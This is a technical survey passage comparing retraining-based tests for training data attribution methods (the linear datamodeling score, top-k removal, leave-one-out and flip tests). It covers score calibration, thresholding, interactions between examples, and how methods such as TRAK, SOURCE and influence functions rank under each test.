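| Test and setting | Calculation | Runs | Shared between methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, MNIST network (Deng, Li and colleagues) | 5,000 images × 1 seed | 5,000 | Yes |
| Leave-one-out, GPT-2 (Li, Le and colleagues) | 51 training sets × 50 seeds | 2,550 | Yes |
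| Leave-one-out, CIFAR-10, to tell perfect scores from useless ones on one query | Estimate above | About 170,000 | Yes |
| LDS, MNIST network (Deng, Li and colleagues) | 50 subsets × 1 seed | 50 | Yes |
| LDS with five seeds | 100 subsets × 5 seeds | 500 | Yes |
| LDS with two seeds and noise correction | 100 subsets × 2 seeds | 200 | Yes |
| LDS, part of CIFAR-10 (Wang and colleagues) | 100 subsets × 50 seeds | 5,000 | Yes |
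| Top-k removal at a single k | 100 queries × 3 seeds | 300 per method | No |
| Flip test (Bae and colleagues) | 100 queries × 6 sizes × 3 seeds | Up to 1,800 per method | No |

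## What each test demands of the size and sign of scores

Top-k removal uses only the order of the scores, whereas the LDS adds them up, so their sizes matter too. Wang and colleagues treat this as a core difference between the two tests. They warn that a single outlier may give a method a poor LDS, and conclude that the LDS requires calibrated scores for all training examples. Calibrated here means that the scores have the right relative sizes, so an example with twice the effect of another has twice the score.

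Wang and colleagues offer the warning as a remark, without an experiment. A small calculation shows that it is partly right.

### Four images and an outlier

Suppose a training set has four images, A to D, and removing each one on its own lowers the ship's margin by 5, 4, 3 and 0 respectively. The effects add exactly and there is no retraining noise. For the LDS, a researcher trains on each of the six possible pairs. For top-k removal, the researcher deletes the two images with the highest scores and records how far the margin falls.

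| Scores for A, B, C, D | Spearman with ELOO | Fall after top-2 removal | LDS | LDS with Pearson instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 0 (perfect) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 100, 4, 3, 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 5, 4, 3, 100 | −0.2 | 5 | −0.54 | −0.92 |
| 5, 4, 0, 3 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

When the outlier is the most helpful image, the LDS hardly falls. The method's only mistake is ranking the pair A and D, with a true sum of 5, above B and C, with a true sum of 7. When the outlier is the useless image D, the LDS falls sharply, but so do the results of the other two tests.

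The scores 5, 4, 0, 3 are harder to reconcile with the claim. They contain no outlier, and top-2 removal gives a perfect result because A and B still have the highest scores. Yet the LDS is only 0.54, far below the 0.94 for scores that exaggerate one effect twentyfold. The LDS also depends on the order of C and D, which top-2 removal ignores.

### Changes that leave a result the same

Another way to compare the tests is to ask how far someone could alter a method's scores without changing its result.

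| Change to all the scores for one query | Top-k removal | Spearman with ELOO | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Add the same number to each | Same | Same | Same |
| Apply any other increasing function, such as cubing | Same | Same | Usually different |
| Reverse all signs | Removes the wrong images | Changes sign | Changes sign |

Adding a number b to every score does not change the LDS, but only because all subsets have the same size. Each sum grows by b times that size, so the order stays the same. If a researcher instead decided whether to keep each image by tossing a coin, the subsets would differ in size and the shift would act like noise. If the true effects averaged zero, a shift equal to the standard deviation of the scores would then reduce a perfect Pearson correlation to about 0.71.

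The reason the LDS depends on relative sizes follows from the earlier derivation of the variance between subsets. The same steps give the covariance between summed scores and summed effects:

Cov(sums) = Cov(scores, effects) · k(N − k)/(N − 1)

where k is now the number of images kept. The factor on the right also appears in both variances, so it cancels in the correlation. If effects add and there is no retraining noise, the Pearson version of the LDS therefore equals the Pearson correlation between individual scores and individual effects, whatever the kept fraction. The Spearman version stays close to it when the sums follow a bell curve, as sums of many comparable scores do. At α = 1 − 1/N there is nothing to add up, and the LDS again depends only on order.

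### Absolute size, zero and comparisons between queries

None of the three tests checks whether a score of 0.2 means that the margin falls by 0.2, so scores that are all ten times too large still pass. For random subsets, a simple way to check this is to regress the retrained margins on the summed scores. The slope is 1 if the absolute sizes are right and 0.1 if all scores are ten times too large. Retraining noise shrinks a correlation towards zero, but it only makes the slope less precise.

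The tests also don't establish where zero lies on the score scale. Subtracting 4 from the scores 5, 4, 3 and 0 gives 1, 0, −1 and −4. The image that scored 3 changes from helpful to harmful, but none of the results above change. For CIFAR-10, adding 0.001 to every score would raise the predicted effect of removing half of the data by 25 margin points. To detect such a shift, a researcher has to compare the predicted fall from the full-data margin with the actual fall, or check the signs of individual ELOO values.

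Some versions of top-k removal depend on where zero falls among the scores, so adding a constant to every score can change their results. The flip test of Bae and colleagues deletes only images with positive scores, so a shift matters if it leaves too few of them. Wang and colleagues describe a test that compares removing the top and bottom 10% of the ranking with removing the images whose scores are smallest in magnitude, and a shift changes which images have the smallest scores in magnitude.

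Each test also compares results within one query before averaging over queries. Multiplying all of a method's scores for the ship by 3 and all its scores for a photograph of a frog by 0.1 would leave its LDS unchanged. A harbour photograph with a score of 0.2 for the ship and 0.4 for the frog may therefore matter more for the ship. This is a problem when finding the queries that an image affects most, or paying its owner according to its total effect. Fitting the regression separately for each query would show whether the slopes agree.

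Prediction error, the squared difference between predicted and actual margins, covers all of these at once. Park and colleagues note that fitting a datamodel minimises this error. However, scores in arbitrary units would fail such a test even if their relative sizes were accurate.

### False scores in a large training set

A false score is more serious among four images than among 50,000. Suppose that one useless image has a score A above the average, and that the other scores have a spread (standard deviation) of s. The outlier adds variance to the predicted sums but tells nothing about the margin, so it multiplies the Pearson version of the LDS by approximately

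1 / √(1 + A²/(N s²))

On CIFAR-10, an outlier of 100 times s lowers the correlation by only 9%, and it takes an outlier of about 387 times s to halve it. On the 3,072 CIFAR-10 images that Wang and colleagues used, an outlier of 96 times s would halve it.

The Spearman correlation in the actual LDS is even more robust. If one false score is so large that every subset containing its example has a higher predicted margin than every subset without it, the remaining scores still determine the order within each of these two groups. With half-size subsets of a large training set, the LDS then drops to half its previous value, and making the false score even larger has no further effect.

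Errors spread over many images are a more likely cause of a low LDS than one very large error. The Pearson version depends on the sum of the squared errors, so an error of 387s on one image lowers the LDS as much as errors of about 17s on 500 images, or 1.7s on every image. Errors of 1.7s would look unremarkable in a list of scores. A method with heavy-tailed errors, a few hundred of them very large, would also do badly, though no single score would be the cause.

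To compare the demands of the LDS and top-k removal, suppose again that the true effects on the ship's margin are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The following scores all start from perfect ones:

| Scores | LDS (Pearson version) | Fall after removing the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 317s |
| Each score replaced by its rank | 0.98 | 317s |
| Each score cubed | 0.77 | 317s |
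| Only the signs kept, ties broken at random | 0.80 | About 80s |
| 100 useless images given scores of 10s | 0.91 | About 0 |

Cubing the scores exaggerates the large ones, which lowers the LDS by almost a quarter but doesn't change the result of top-k removal. Wang and colleagues have this kind of case in mind. The last row shows the opposite. A hundred false scores of 10s fill the first hundred places, because the largest true effect is only about 4.2s. Removing those images has no effect, yet the LDS is still 0.91. Top-k removal is therefore much more sensitive than the LDS to errors at the very top of the ranking, and much less sensitive to errors in the rest of it.

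The LDS also requires little calibration in this example. Replacing the scores with their ranks keeps only their order, but lowers the LDS by just 2%. The loss would be greater if a few images had much larger effects than a normal distribution allows. Anyone with stored LDS results can recompute the LDS with ranks in place of real scores, without further retraining. A much higher value would suggest that the method orders examples well but gets the sizes of their scores wrong.

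### Setting small scores to zero

Park and colleagues adapt TRAK's scores with soft thresholding, a standard way to remove noise from a signal that is mostly zero. For a threshold t, the new score is

- score − t, if the score is above t
- score + t, if the score is below −t
- 0, otherwise.

Their reason is a claim by Ilyas and colleagues that a prediction often depends on only a few training images. The small scores of the other images are then mostly error, and the LDS adds up these errors.

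For example, suppose 250 of 50,000 images each have an effect of +10, another 250 have an effect of −10, and the rest have none. A method estimates each effect with a random error of standard deviation 1. The 500 important images stand out, but the accumulated errors contribute as much variance to the sums as the effects do, so the Pearson version of the LDS is only 0.71. Applying a threshold of 3 to the estimates raises it to 0.99.

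Soft thresholding does not change the result of top-k removal as long as at least k scores remain above zero. It never reverses the order of two scores, so the same 250 images have the highest scores before and after. The Spearman correlation with ELOO changes only because many scores are now tied. A gain in LDS from thresholding is therefore not evidence that a method has become better at finding the most influential examples.

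Thresholding can also lower the LDS. With perfect scores for normally distributed effects, a threshold of s lowers it from 1 to 0.82, because the many small effects it discards are real. Park and colleagues avoid this risk by tuning the threshold on the LDS. Their ablations, which remove or change one part of TRAK at a time, were run without thresholding, so they do not show how much of TRAK's LDS comes from thresholding.

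### Averaging and normalising

Averaging scores over several models can improve results on all three tests. TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, was 0.096 with scores from one model, and Park and colleagues obtained about 0.5 with many. Averaging gives much of this benefit even with few training runs. On CIFAR-10, averaging over 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

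Other methods need several models to produce any score. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model to be explained and continues training it several times, each time on a different random subset and with small random changes to the objective. It then records the loss of every training example and query in each resulting model. A training example's attribution score for a query is the covariance of their losses across these models. If changes that raise the loss on a harbour photograph also tend to raise it on the ship, the photograph gets a positive score. Under the paper's approximations, the expected covariance is proportional to an influence function.

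A curve that Pan and colleagues fitted to their CIFAR-10 results puts the LDS at

0.16 · (1 − e^(−0.085K))

for K models. By this formula, eight models reach half of the maximum and 27 reach 90%. The rest of the gap to a perfect LDS must come from errors that averaging cannot remove, or from retraining noise in the test.

Like Wang and colleagues, Pan and colleagues worry about outliers, in particular training examples with very large gradients. They therefore divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, which turns it into a correlation. The query's standard deviation is the same for every training example, so dividing by it affects none of the tests. Dividing by the training example's standard deviation changes the relative sizes of the scores and can change their ranking.

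On CIFAR-10, the change raised the LDS from 0.124 to 0.130 for the main version of the method and from 0.081 to 0.109 for a version modelled on TRAK. A third version stayed at 0.126. The gains are modest and reported without confidence intervals. Even a small rise is notable, because an example with a large gradient may really have a large effect, and a correlation removes that difference. One explanation is that the method overestimated the effects of such examples. Pan and colleagues also observe that the images ranked highest by correlation look more like the query, but resemblance is poor evidence of influence.

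### Underestimated effects and their rescaling

Influence functions have a more systematic problem with size. Their extrapolation keeps the curvature of the loss fixed. Removing the example altogether also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the parameters move further than predicted. In linear regression the error has an exact form:

effect of removal = influence estimate / (1 − hᵢ)

The number hᵢ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the fit at that example depends on the example itself. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Underestimation is therefore worst for large models fitted to little data.

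The four second-hand chairs of K and Søgaard are an extreme case. If the three heavy chairs weigh 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg, the 3 kg chair has a leverage of 0.986, because the fitted line passes almost exactly through the only point at the light end. Removing that chair changes the predicted height by 5 cm, but its influence estimate is only about 0.07 cm. The estimates for the other chairs are between 60% and 71% of the true effects.

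If all leverages were equal, the influence function estimates would all be too small by the same factor, and no correlation or ranking would change. When leverages differ, as with the chairs, influence functions can rank the most important example last, and all three tests can reveal the error. Dividing each estimate by 1 − hᵢ corrects the error.

The formula for logistic regression on which Park and colleagues built TRAK contains a similar denominator. They left it out because including it made no meaningful difference. On CIFAR-2, the LDS was 0.499 with or without it. This doesn't show that the scores had the right size, because if most images had similar leverages, the LDS would barely change even if every score were far too small. Even with the denominator included, summing the scores for a group can give the wrong total, because each removal changes the leverage of the remaining examples.

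Damping also makes estimates the wrong size. To keep the inverse Hessian stable, most implementations add a small number to the curvature in every direction of parameter space. With damping of 0.01, the part of an estimate that comes from a direction with curvature 1 keeps 99% of its size, but the part from a direction with curvature 0.001 keeps only 9%. Training examples differ in how much of their gradient lies in low-curvature directions, so damping distorts the sizes of their estimates relative to each other.

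Wang and colleagues show that stopping an iterative calculation of the inverse Hessian early has nearly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(aJ), where J is the number of steps and a is the step size. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, discarding the flat directions clearly lowered the LDS of influence functions. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up convergence in those directions and usually converges within 200 steps. LDS improves as the flat directions converge, which is good evidence that correcting the relative sizes of scores helps.

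### When TRAK separates strong from weak influence

Inaccurate scores can still be useful if they rank the influential examples highest. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares TRAK's scores with the exact effect of refitting a model without one example. It finds that TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking, but under certain conditions does preserve the separation between strong and weak influence.

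The analysis covers two extreme cases, a query identical to the training example and a query independent of the training set. Let n be the number of training examples and ‖β‖ the length of the true parameter vector, which is assumed to be large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the training example's influence is about ‖β‖²/n on an identical query and at most about ‖β‖/n on an independent one.

TRAK first replaces the network with a linear approximation. The resulting error can be as large as the influence itself, but the scores of identical and unrelated examples remain far apart. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. The random projection, which shrinks the gradients from d dimensions to k, reduces this separation the most. It multiplies the scores of identical examples by about k/d, but those of unrelated examples only by about √(k/d). Keeping 1% of the dimensions therefore shrinks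 the scores of identical examples a hundredfold and those of unrelated examples tenfold. The scores remain separated if k is much larger than d/‖β‖².

Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulated classification task with three classes and 200 parameters. The table gives the 5% quantile for identical queries divided by the 95% quantile for independent ones. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap.

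| Score | Identical query, low value | Independent query, high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linear approximation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, k = 0.75d | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| TRAK, k = 0.5d | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| TRAK, k = 0.25d | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, k = 0.1d | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

A guarantee of this kind is more relevant to top-k removal than to the LDS, which also depends on the relative sizes of the many weaker scores. The main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, but most image classifiers have far more parameters than examples. An experiment on CIFAR-10 gave qualitatively similar results.

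The theory also does not fully explain the choice of k. Park and colleagues found that the LDS first rises with k and then falls, perhaps because a smaller projection keeps the method from fitting noise. Wang and colleagues tried eight values of k between 128 and 20,480 for TRAK on their subset of CIFAR-10, and 512 worked best.

Averaging relaxes the condition on k. With M independent models and projections, M times k only needs to be much larger than d/‖β‖², since the scores of unrelated examples partly cancel out. TRAK, however, averages two factors of its formula separately and then multiplies them. Tong and colleagues prove that this leaves an error in the size of the scores that adding models generally does not remove, although the separation survives. Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.499 with separate averaging and 0.416 without it, so separate averaging predicted the order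 of the retrained margins better despite the error in size.

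## Redundant and interacting examples

Many of the calculations so far assumed that the effects of individual examples add up. When they don't, each of the three tests has a different right answer, even with all retraining noise averaged away.

Suppose CIFAR-10 contains two copies of the same harbour photograph and the network needs only one. The ship's margin falls by 1 if both copies are missing and otherwise stays the same.

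| Change to the training data | Effect on the ship's margin |
|---|---|
| Remove one copy from the full training set (ELOO) | 0 |
| Add one copy to a random half of the data | 0.5 on average |
| Remove both copies | 1 |

A random half of the training data lacks the other copy about half of the time, and adding a copy raises the margin only then. All three numbers are correct, but no pair of scores can match both the first row and the last, because two scores of 0 don't add up to 1.

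Now suppose that two different photographs help only together, so removing either or both lowers the margin by 1. Each has an ELOO of 1, and adding these wrongly predicts that removing both lowers the margin by 2. The average effect of each in a random half is again 0.5. Scores based on random halves therefore can't distinguish redundant photographs from ones that help only together.

### Information that several examples share

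Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) argue in *Integrated Influence* that leave-one-out removes only the information unique to an example. Information the example shares with others stays in the training set, so the example gets no credit for it.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a small regression in which removing a training point close to the test point leaves the fitted curve unchanged. They attribute this to two neighbouring points that support the same prediction. However, the curve passes exactly through the removed point, and removing a point with no error doesn't change a least-squares fit as long as the other points still determine the curve. The duplicated photograph is a clearer example of shared information.

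The alternative method starts from a baseline dataset with the same inputs but uninformative labels. It gradually changes the labels back to their real values and adds up each example's influence along the way, so examples that share information also get credit. The scores depend on the baseline and the path, and they do not predict the effect of a deletion. For example, when a photographer asks what would change if the company deleted one copy of her duplicated photograph, the right answer is zero.

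Zero scores are a problem for someone choosing training data. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on chains of three additions, such as 2 → 6 → 13 → 16. In one version, 12 groups of training examples taught the additions, and two groups supplied identical examples of each addition a chain needed. Removing any one group left the training data unchanged, so every exact leave-one-out effect was zero.

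Heidari and colleagues then used several methods to pick four groups for each of ten chains. The groups picked by leave-one-out covered all three additions in 10% of cases. A linear datamodel reached 65%, and several nonlinear ones reached 100%.

### Shapley, Banzhaf and average marginal effects

A single curve connects ELOO with several other scores. Keep every other training example with probability t, and let g(t) be the average effect of adding example i to the resulting subset. For a photograph with one duplicate, g(t) = 1 − t, the chance that the other copy is missing. Heidari and colleagues show how to read three scores from the curve:

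- ELOO is its value at t = 1, where all other examples are present.
- The Banzhaf value is its value at t = 1/2, where every subset of the others is equally likely.
- The Shapley value is its average over all t from 0 to 1.

An average marginal effect is more general, because the researcher chooses how much weight each t gets. If effects add exactly, the curve is flat and all these scores are equal. With c copies of the photograph, g(t) = (1 − t)^(c−1), and the scores drift apart as c grows:

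| Copies | ELOO | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Fall after removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 1 |

Shapley values always add up to the total gain from the whole training set, a property called efficiency, so ten copies of an example each get a tenth of their combined credit. Efficiency is attractive for dividing a payment among the people who supplied the data. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) reports an argument that machine learning does not need efficiency, since applications such as finding bad data use only the ranking of the scores. Scores that satisfy Shapley's other three axioms but not necessarily efficiency are called semivalues. They include ELOO and the Banzhaf value.

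### Stable rankings under noisy training

Wang and Jia wanted a semivalue whose ranking changes little when training is noisy. They measured the model's accuracy on held-out data rather than its output on one query. They estimated the values of 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs with different seeds. The average Spearman correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so averaging over subset sizes did not by itself make the ranking repeatable.

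Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, exponentially larger than that of leave-one-out or the Shapley value. The safety margin is the smallest overall change to the accuracies of all 2ⁿ subsets that can reverse the order of at least one pair of examples i and j. The definition covers only pairs in which, at every subset size, adding i gives an accuracy at least τ higher than adding j, averaged over all subsets of that size.

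Leave-one-out ranks i against j by comparing just two subsets, the full data without i and the full data without j, so a small error in either can reverse the order. The Banzhaf value gives all subsets equal weight, so an error in one of them has very little effect. One set of trained models can also be used to estimate the Banzhaf values of all examples.

This is a worst-case guarantee. Wang and Jia deliberately assume nothing about the noise distribution, so the theorem doesn't establish how often rankings change under ordinary variation between seeds. It also doesn't cover pairs whose order depends on subset size. For example, a photograph that always adds 0.1 to the margin ranks above a duplicated one by ELOO (0.1 against 0) but below it by Banzhaf value (0.1 against 0.5). More stable estimates don't determine which order is right for a given purpose.

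### The best additive scores at each kept fraction

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) generalised a result that Ilyas and colleagues proved for random halves. If each example enters the training set independently with probability p, the best least-squares additive score for example i is g(p) on the curve above. An LDS test at kept fraction α therefore favours scores close to g(α).

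Saunshi and colleagues also show that the penalty in Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels amounts to soft thresholding of these average effects.

Even the best additive scores leave an error that comes entirely from interactions between two or more examples. For the duplicated photograph, its size depends strongly on p. The table treats the two copies as the only influence on the margin:

| Chance of keeping each image | Best score per copy | Variance explained | Highest possible Pearson correlation |
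|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 95% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.43 |

Small subsets usually contain at most one copy, so the copies act almost independently. In large subsets, the margin falls only in the rare case that both copies are missing, and a sum of two scores describes this pattern poorly.

To explain why linear datamodels nevertheless fit well, Saunshi and colleagues start from an intuition about overlapping training sets. Two large random subsets with many examples in common should produce networks that behave similarly on a query. They call this noise stability and prove that

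leftover error ≤ (1 − h) / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ measures how much more the two subsets overlap than independent ones would. The agreement h is the average product of the two outputs, divided by the average squared output. In one experiment, h was above 0.9 for about 44% of 1,000 test examples. Linear fits were best for queries that the networks confidently got right or wrong, and worse for those near the decision boundary.

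High noise stability does not guarantee that a high LDS is possible. The LDS depends only on differences between subsets, whereas the leftover error is a share of the average squared output, which includes the output's constant part. A confident query with a margin of about 5 in every subset would have a small leftover error even if no additive scores could predict the small differences between subsets. In the last row of the table above, if the margin is 1 with at least one copy and 0 with none, the leftover error is only 0.8% of the average squared margin but 82% of the variance.

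### The most damaging group

Interactions also affect top-k removal. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, study how to find the group of at most k training examples whose removal changes a prediction most. They work mainly with linear regression, where an exact formula gives the effect of removing any group. Influence estimates of the wrong size can rank the wrong example first, but Hu and colleagues show that even ranking by exact leave-one-out effects can select the wrong group.

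One cause is amplification, in which a group has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects. Removing c identical copies of a data point changes the prediction by

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one copy, where h is now the leverage of each copy. This factor is always greater than c and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. For example, take two pairs of identical points:

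| Pair | Leverage of each point | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 1 | 6 |

Top-2 removal deletes the first pair, although deleting the second would do more damage.

The other cause is cancellation. Removing the two points with the largest individual effects, both positive, can change the prediction less than removing the first alone. Removing the first point moves the fitted line, and the second point may then lie on the other side of it. If so, removing the second point moves the prediction back toward its original value.

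A partial remedy is the adaptive greedy algorithm, which Hu and colleagues credit to Kuschnig and colleagues. It removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates all the effects and repeats until it has removed k examples. Hu and colleagues prove that it finds the best pair in their cancellation setting, provided this pair includes the example with the largest single effect.

The algorithm can still fail under amplification. In the table above, it would start with a point from the first pair, so it could never select the second pair alone. It would also have no reason to pick either copy of the duplicated harbour photograph first, because each has a single effect of zero. Hu and colleagues suggest second-order approximations for such clusters because they include the interaction between each pair of examples.

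Hu and colleagues compared adaptive with ordinary greedy selection for linear regression on UCI Concrete, logistic regression on a small tabular dataset and a two-layer network on MNIST. In all three, adaptive selection had a larger average effect and did better on more test points at every group size. For MNIST, they averaged over five models with the same initial weights but different seeds. Retraining all five after each of 500 removals would take 2,500 runs for a single query, so they used approximations.

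A method can therefore do better on top-k removal than one with perfectly accurate ELOO scores by choosing a better combination of examples. A method that accounts for interactions should do well on this test, but accounting for them may not help it match ELOO scores for individual examples.

The same problem arises when choosing data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment that selected 500 to 5,000 training images from MNIST and FashionMNIST and trained a new network on them. Selecting images by ordinary influence scores gave a higher test loss than selecting them at random. The subsets could omit entire classes. A second method, from earlier work, improved on ordinary influence scores but was still worse than random selection at most subset sizes.

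### Direct predictions against summed scores

Heidari and colleagues tested how much predictive accuracy a method loses by adding up scores, using datamodels that can represent interactions. For each fitted datamodel, they made one prediction for each training subset directly with the datamodel and another by summing the datamodel's Shapley values for the groups in that subset.

The main comparison used eight groups of training examples for the chains of additions. Each chain needed three additions, and two groups taught each of them. Heidari and colleagues trained a transformer on all 256 subsets of the groups, fitted the datamodels to 128 of the results and tested them on unseen subsets of four groups. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the retrained outcomes for some of the datamodels:

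| Fitted datamodel | Summed Shapley values (LDS) | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Quadratic, with interactions between pairs | 0.377 | 0.730 |
| RBF kernel, a general nonlinear method | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| Tensor train, a compact model of many interactions | 0.358 | 0.697 |

The nonlinear datamodels lost about half of their correlation when reduced to one score per group. An idealised version of the task shows that much of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a subset succeeds exactly when it teaches all three additions. On subsets of four groups, exact Shapley values then have an LDS of only about 0.53, while a perfect direct prediction has a correlation of 1.

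On a version with 12 groups, the tensor train's direct predictions had a correlation of 0.164, compared with 0.031 for its summed scores. The other direct predictions were all below 0.05, so this test is mainly evidence that the task was hard. The eight-group results also come from a single training seed and a task designed to have strong interactions. The scores came from datamodels fitted to whole groups, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy influence functions or TRAK lose when their scores are summed.

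In Heidari and colleagues' less artificial experiments, modelling interactions helped by varying amounts. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different combinations of short documents about sport and music. A linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in held-out results, and a tensor model with interactions explained 67%. The difference was larger for a simple classifier of news articles with ten training groups. After seeing half of all subsets, the linear datamodel had a squared error of 48% of the variance, compared with 1.4% for the best tensor model. Each group contained about a third or a half of one news class, so removing several groups could delete most of a class. Interactions between single articles are probably much weaker.

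Additivity can also change during training. Heidari and colleagues followed models as they learned arithmetic from eight groups of training data, and measured the share of variance between subsets that the best linear prediction left unexplained. For problems with five operations, this share peaked at about 66% and fell to 22% by the last checkpoint. Additive scores could therefore reach a Pearson correlation of at most about 0.58 at the peak and 0.88 at the last checkpoint. The two halves of the five-operation training data complemented each other while the model was learning the task but were redundant at the end.

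### Poor scores or a non-additive behaviour

A low LDS may mean that the scores are poor or that no additive scores could do much better. Heidari and colleagues give an extreme example with four training groups, where a subset succeeds only if it contains group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Every group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the predicted sum is 1/2 for all six pairs of groups, although four pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined because the predictions are constant, even though the Shapley values are exact.

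The Spearman correlation is zero for any scores that don't give all pairs the same sum, because swapping the two chosen groups for the two left out reverses a pair's place in any additive ranking but never changes whether the pair succeeds.

For the Pearson version of the LDS, a simple formula separates the possible causes of a low value:

observed correlation = √A × q × 1/√(1 + λ/R)

The measured correlation is the product of √A, q and the attenuation from retraining noise. A is the share of the variance between subsets that the best additive scores explain, and q is the correlation between a method's scores and those best scores. The factors multiply because the part of the output due to interactions is uncorrelated with every additive prediction. If A is 0.64, q is 0.5 and noise leaves 77% of the correlation, the measured correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.77 ≈ 0.31. Better scores could at most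 double it, by raising q to 1.

Researchers can estimate A by fitting a linear datamodel, but this requires retraining many models. Saunshi and colleagues propose estimating the linear datamodel's leftover error directly. For a given precision, the number of subsets their method needs does not grow with the size of the training set. Dividing the leftover error by the variance between subsets gives 1 − A.

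Hu and colleagues ask whether methods with a high LDS are better or just fit the additive assumption more closely. Methods that give each example one fixed score all make additive predictions, because they sum those scores, so additivity alone gives none of them an advantage over the others. Among these methods, the LDS favours those whose scores are closest to the average effects at the chosen α. But methods that make predictions directly for whole subsets, or recalculate scores after each removal, lose their main advantage when a researcher reduces them to one score per example.

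On CIFAR-10, the strong linear relation that Ilyas and colleagues found for random halves suggests that A is high for many queries, so low LDS values there probably reflect poor scores or noise. But a high A at α = 0.5 doesn't rule out strong interactions. If ten copies of the harbour photograph support the ship's margin, a random half lacks all of them only about once in 1,000 draws, so their joint effect adds almost nothing to the variance between subsets. Deleting all ten lowers the margin by 1, but the best additive scores for them add up to only 0.02, and an otherwise accurate method could have an LDS close to 1.

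## How attribution methods rank under each test

The order of attribution methods can change from one retraining test to another for four reasons. Retraining noise may hide a real difference between methods or create a false one. A method may rank examples well but get the relative sizes of their scores wrong, which lowers its LDS without affecting top-k removal. Examples may interact, so that the best single examples don't form the best group. A method may also estimate something that one of the tests doesn't measure. Telling these causes apart requires varying one while holding the others fixed, but most studies that ran several tests were designed for other purposes.

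### Nine methods on linear and neural models

The *dattri* benchmark includes one such contrast, because it covers models with and without much retraining noise. Deng, Li and colleagues rated nine methods by leave-one-out correlation and by LDS, on logistic regression and on neural networks. The ratings were similar to random, better than random or much better than random.

| Method | Logistic regression, leave-one-out | Logistic regression, LDS | Neural networks, leave-one-out | Neural networks, LDS |
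|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, explicit Hessian | Much better | Much better | Random | Random |
| Influence functions, two iterative approximations | Much better | Much better | Random | Better |
| Influence functions, Arnoldi approximation | Better | Better | Random | Random |
| TracIn and two simpler versions | Better | Better | Random | Better |
| Representer points | Better | Better | Random | Random |
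| TRAK | Much better | Much better | Random | Much better |

On logistic regression, which has almost no retraining noise, each method gets the same rating on both tests, so neither score sizes nor interactions changed any method's rating. But the ratings have only three levels, so they could hide changes of order within a level.

On neural networks, leave-one-out fails to produce a ranking of attribution methods, so it doesn't contradict the LDS ranking. Noise from single runs is a likely cause, but probably not the only one. Repeating the leave-one-out runs with several seeds would help show how much of the failure is due to noise.

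The benchmark also tests how well methods find mislabeled training examples. Grad-Cos, a simple version of TracIn that uses the cosine between two gradients, does no better than random on this task, even on logistic regression, where it beats random on both retraining tests. The task relies on self-influence, the influence of a training example on itself, and the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, so Grad-Cos gives every example the same score.

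In 2024, Deng, Li and colleagues concluded that TRAK generally outperformed the other methods. In the 2026 flip tests of Tailor and colleagues, which used scores from a single model, the ranking varied by dataset. TRAK was the strongest established method on CIFAR-10, but influence functions with EK-FAC were stronger on Fashion-MNIST and on the text task RTE.

### An apparent reversal on CIFAR-10

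Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with TRAK, TracIn, influence functions and embedding similarity. When they combined scores from ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. Yet in the flip test on CIFAR-10, SOURCE was the best at finding images whose removal caused a misclassification.

The number of models used may explain why SOURCE led the flip test but not the LDS with ten models. This is a simpler explanation than SOURCE ranking the top images well but getting the sizes of its scores wrong. With scores from a single model, SOURCE also led the LDS on CIFAR-10, and Bae and colleagues don't mention combining scores for the flip test. If they used single-model scores there, SOURCE led both tests under the same conditions. It lost first place only when the methods used ten models, which helped some methods more than others. TRAK may also have benefited from using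 networks trained on random halves of the data.

The published comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the kind of test and the number of models may have changed together. Running the flip test with ten-model scores would separate them. Recomputing the LDS from ranks would show whether score sizes mattered. SOURCE led both tests on FashionMNIST and RTE, so there is no disagreement about the top method to explain on those datasets.

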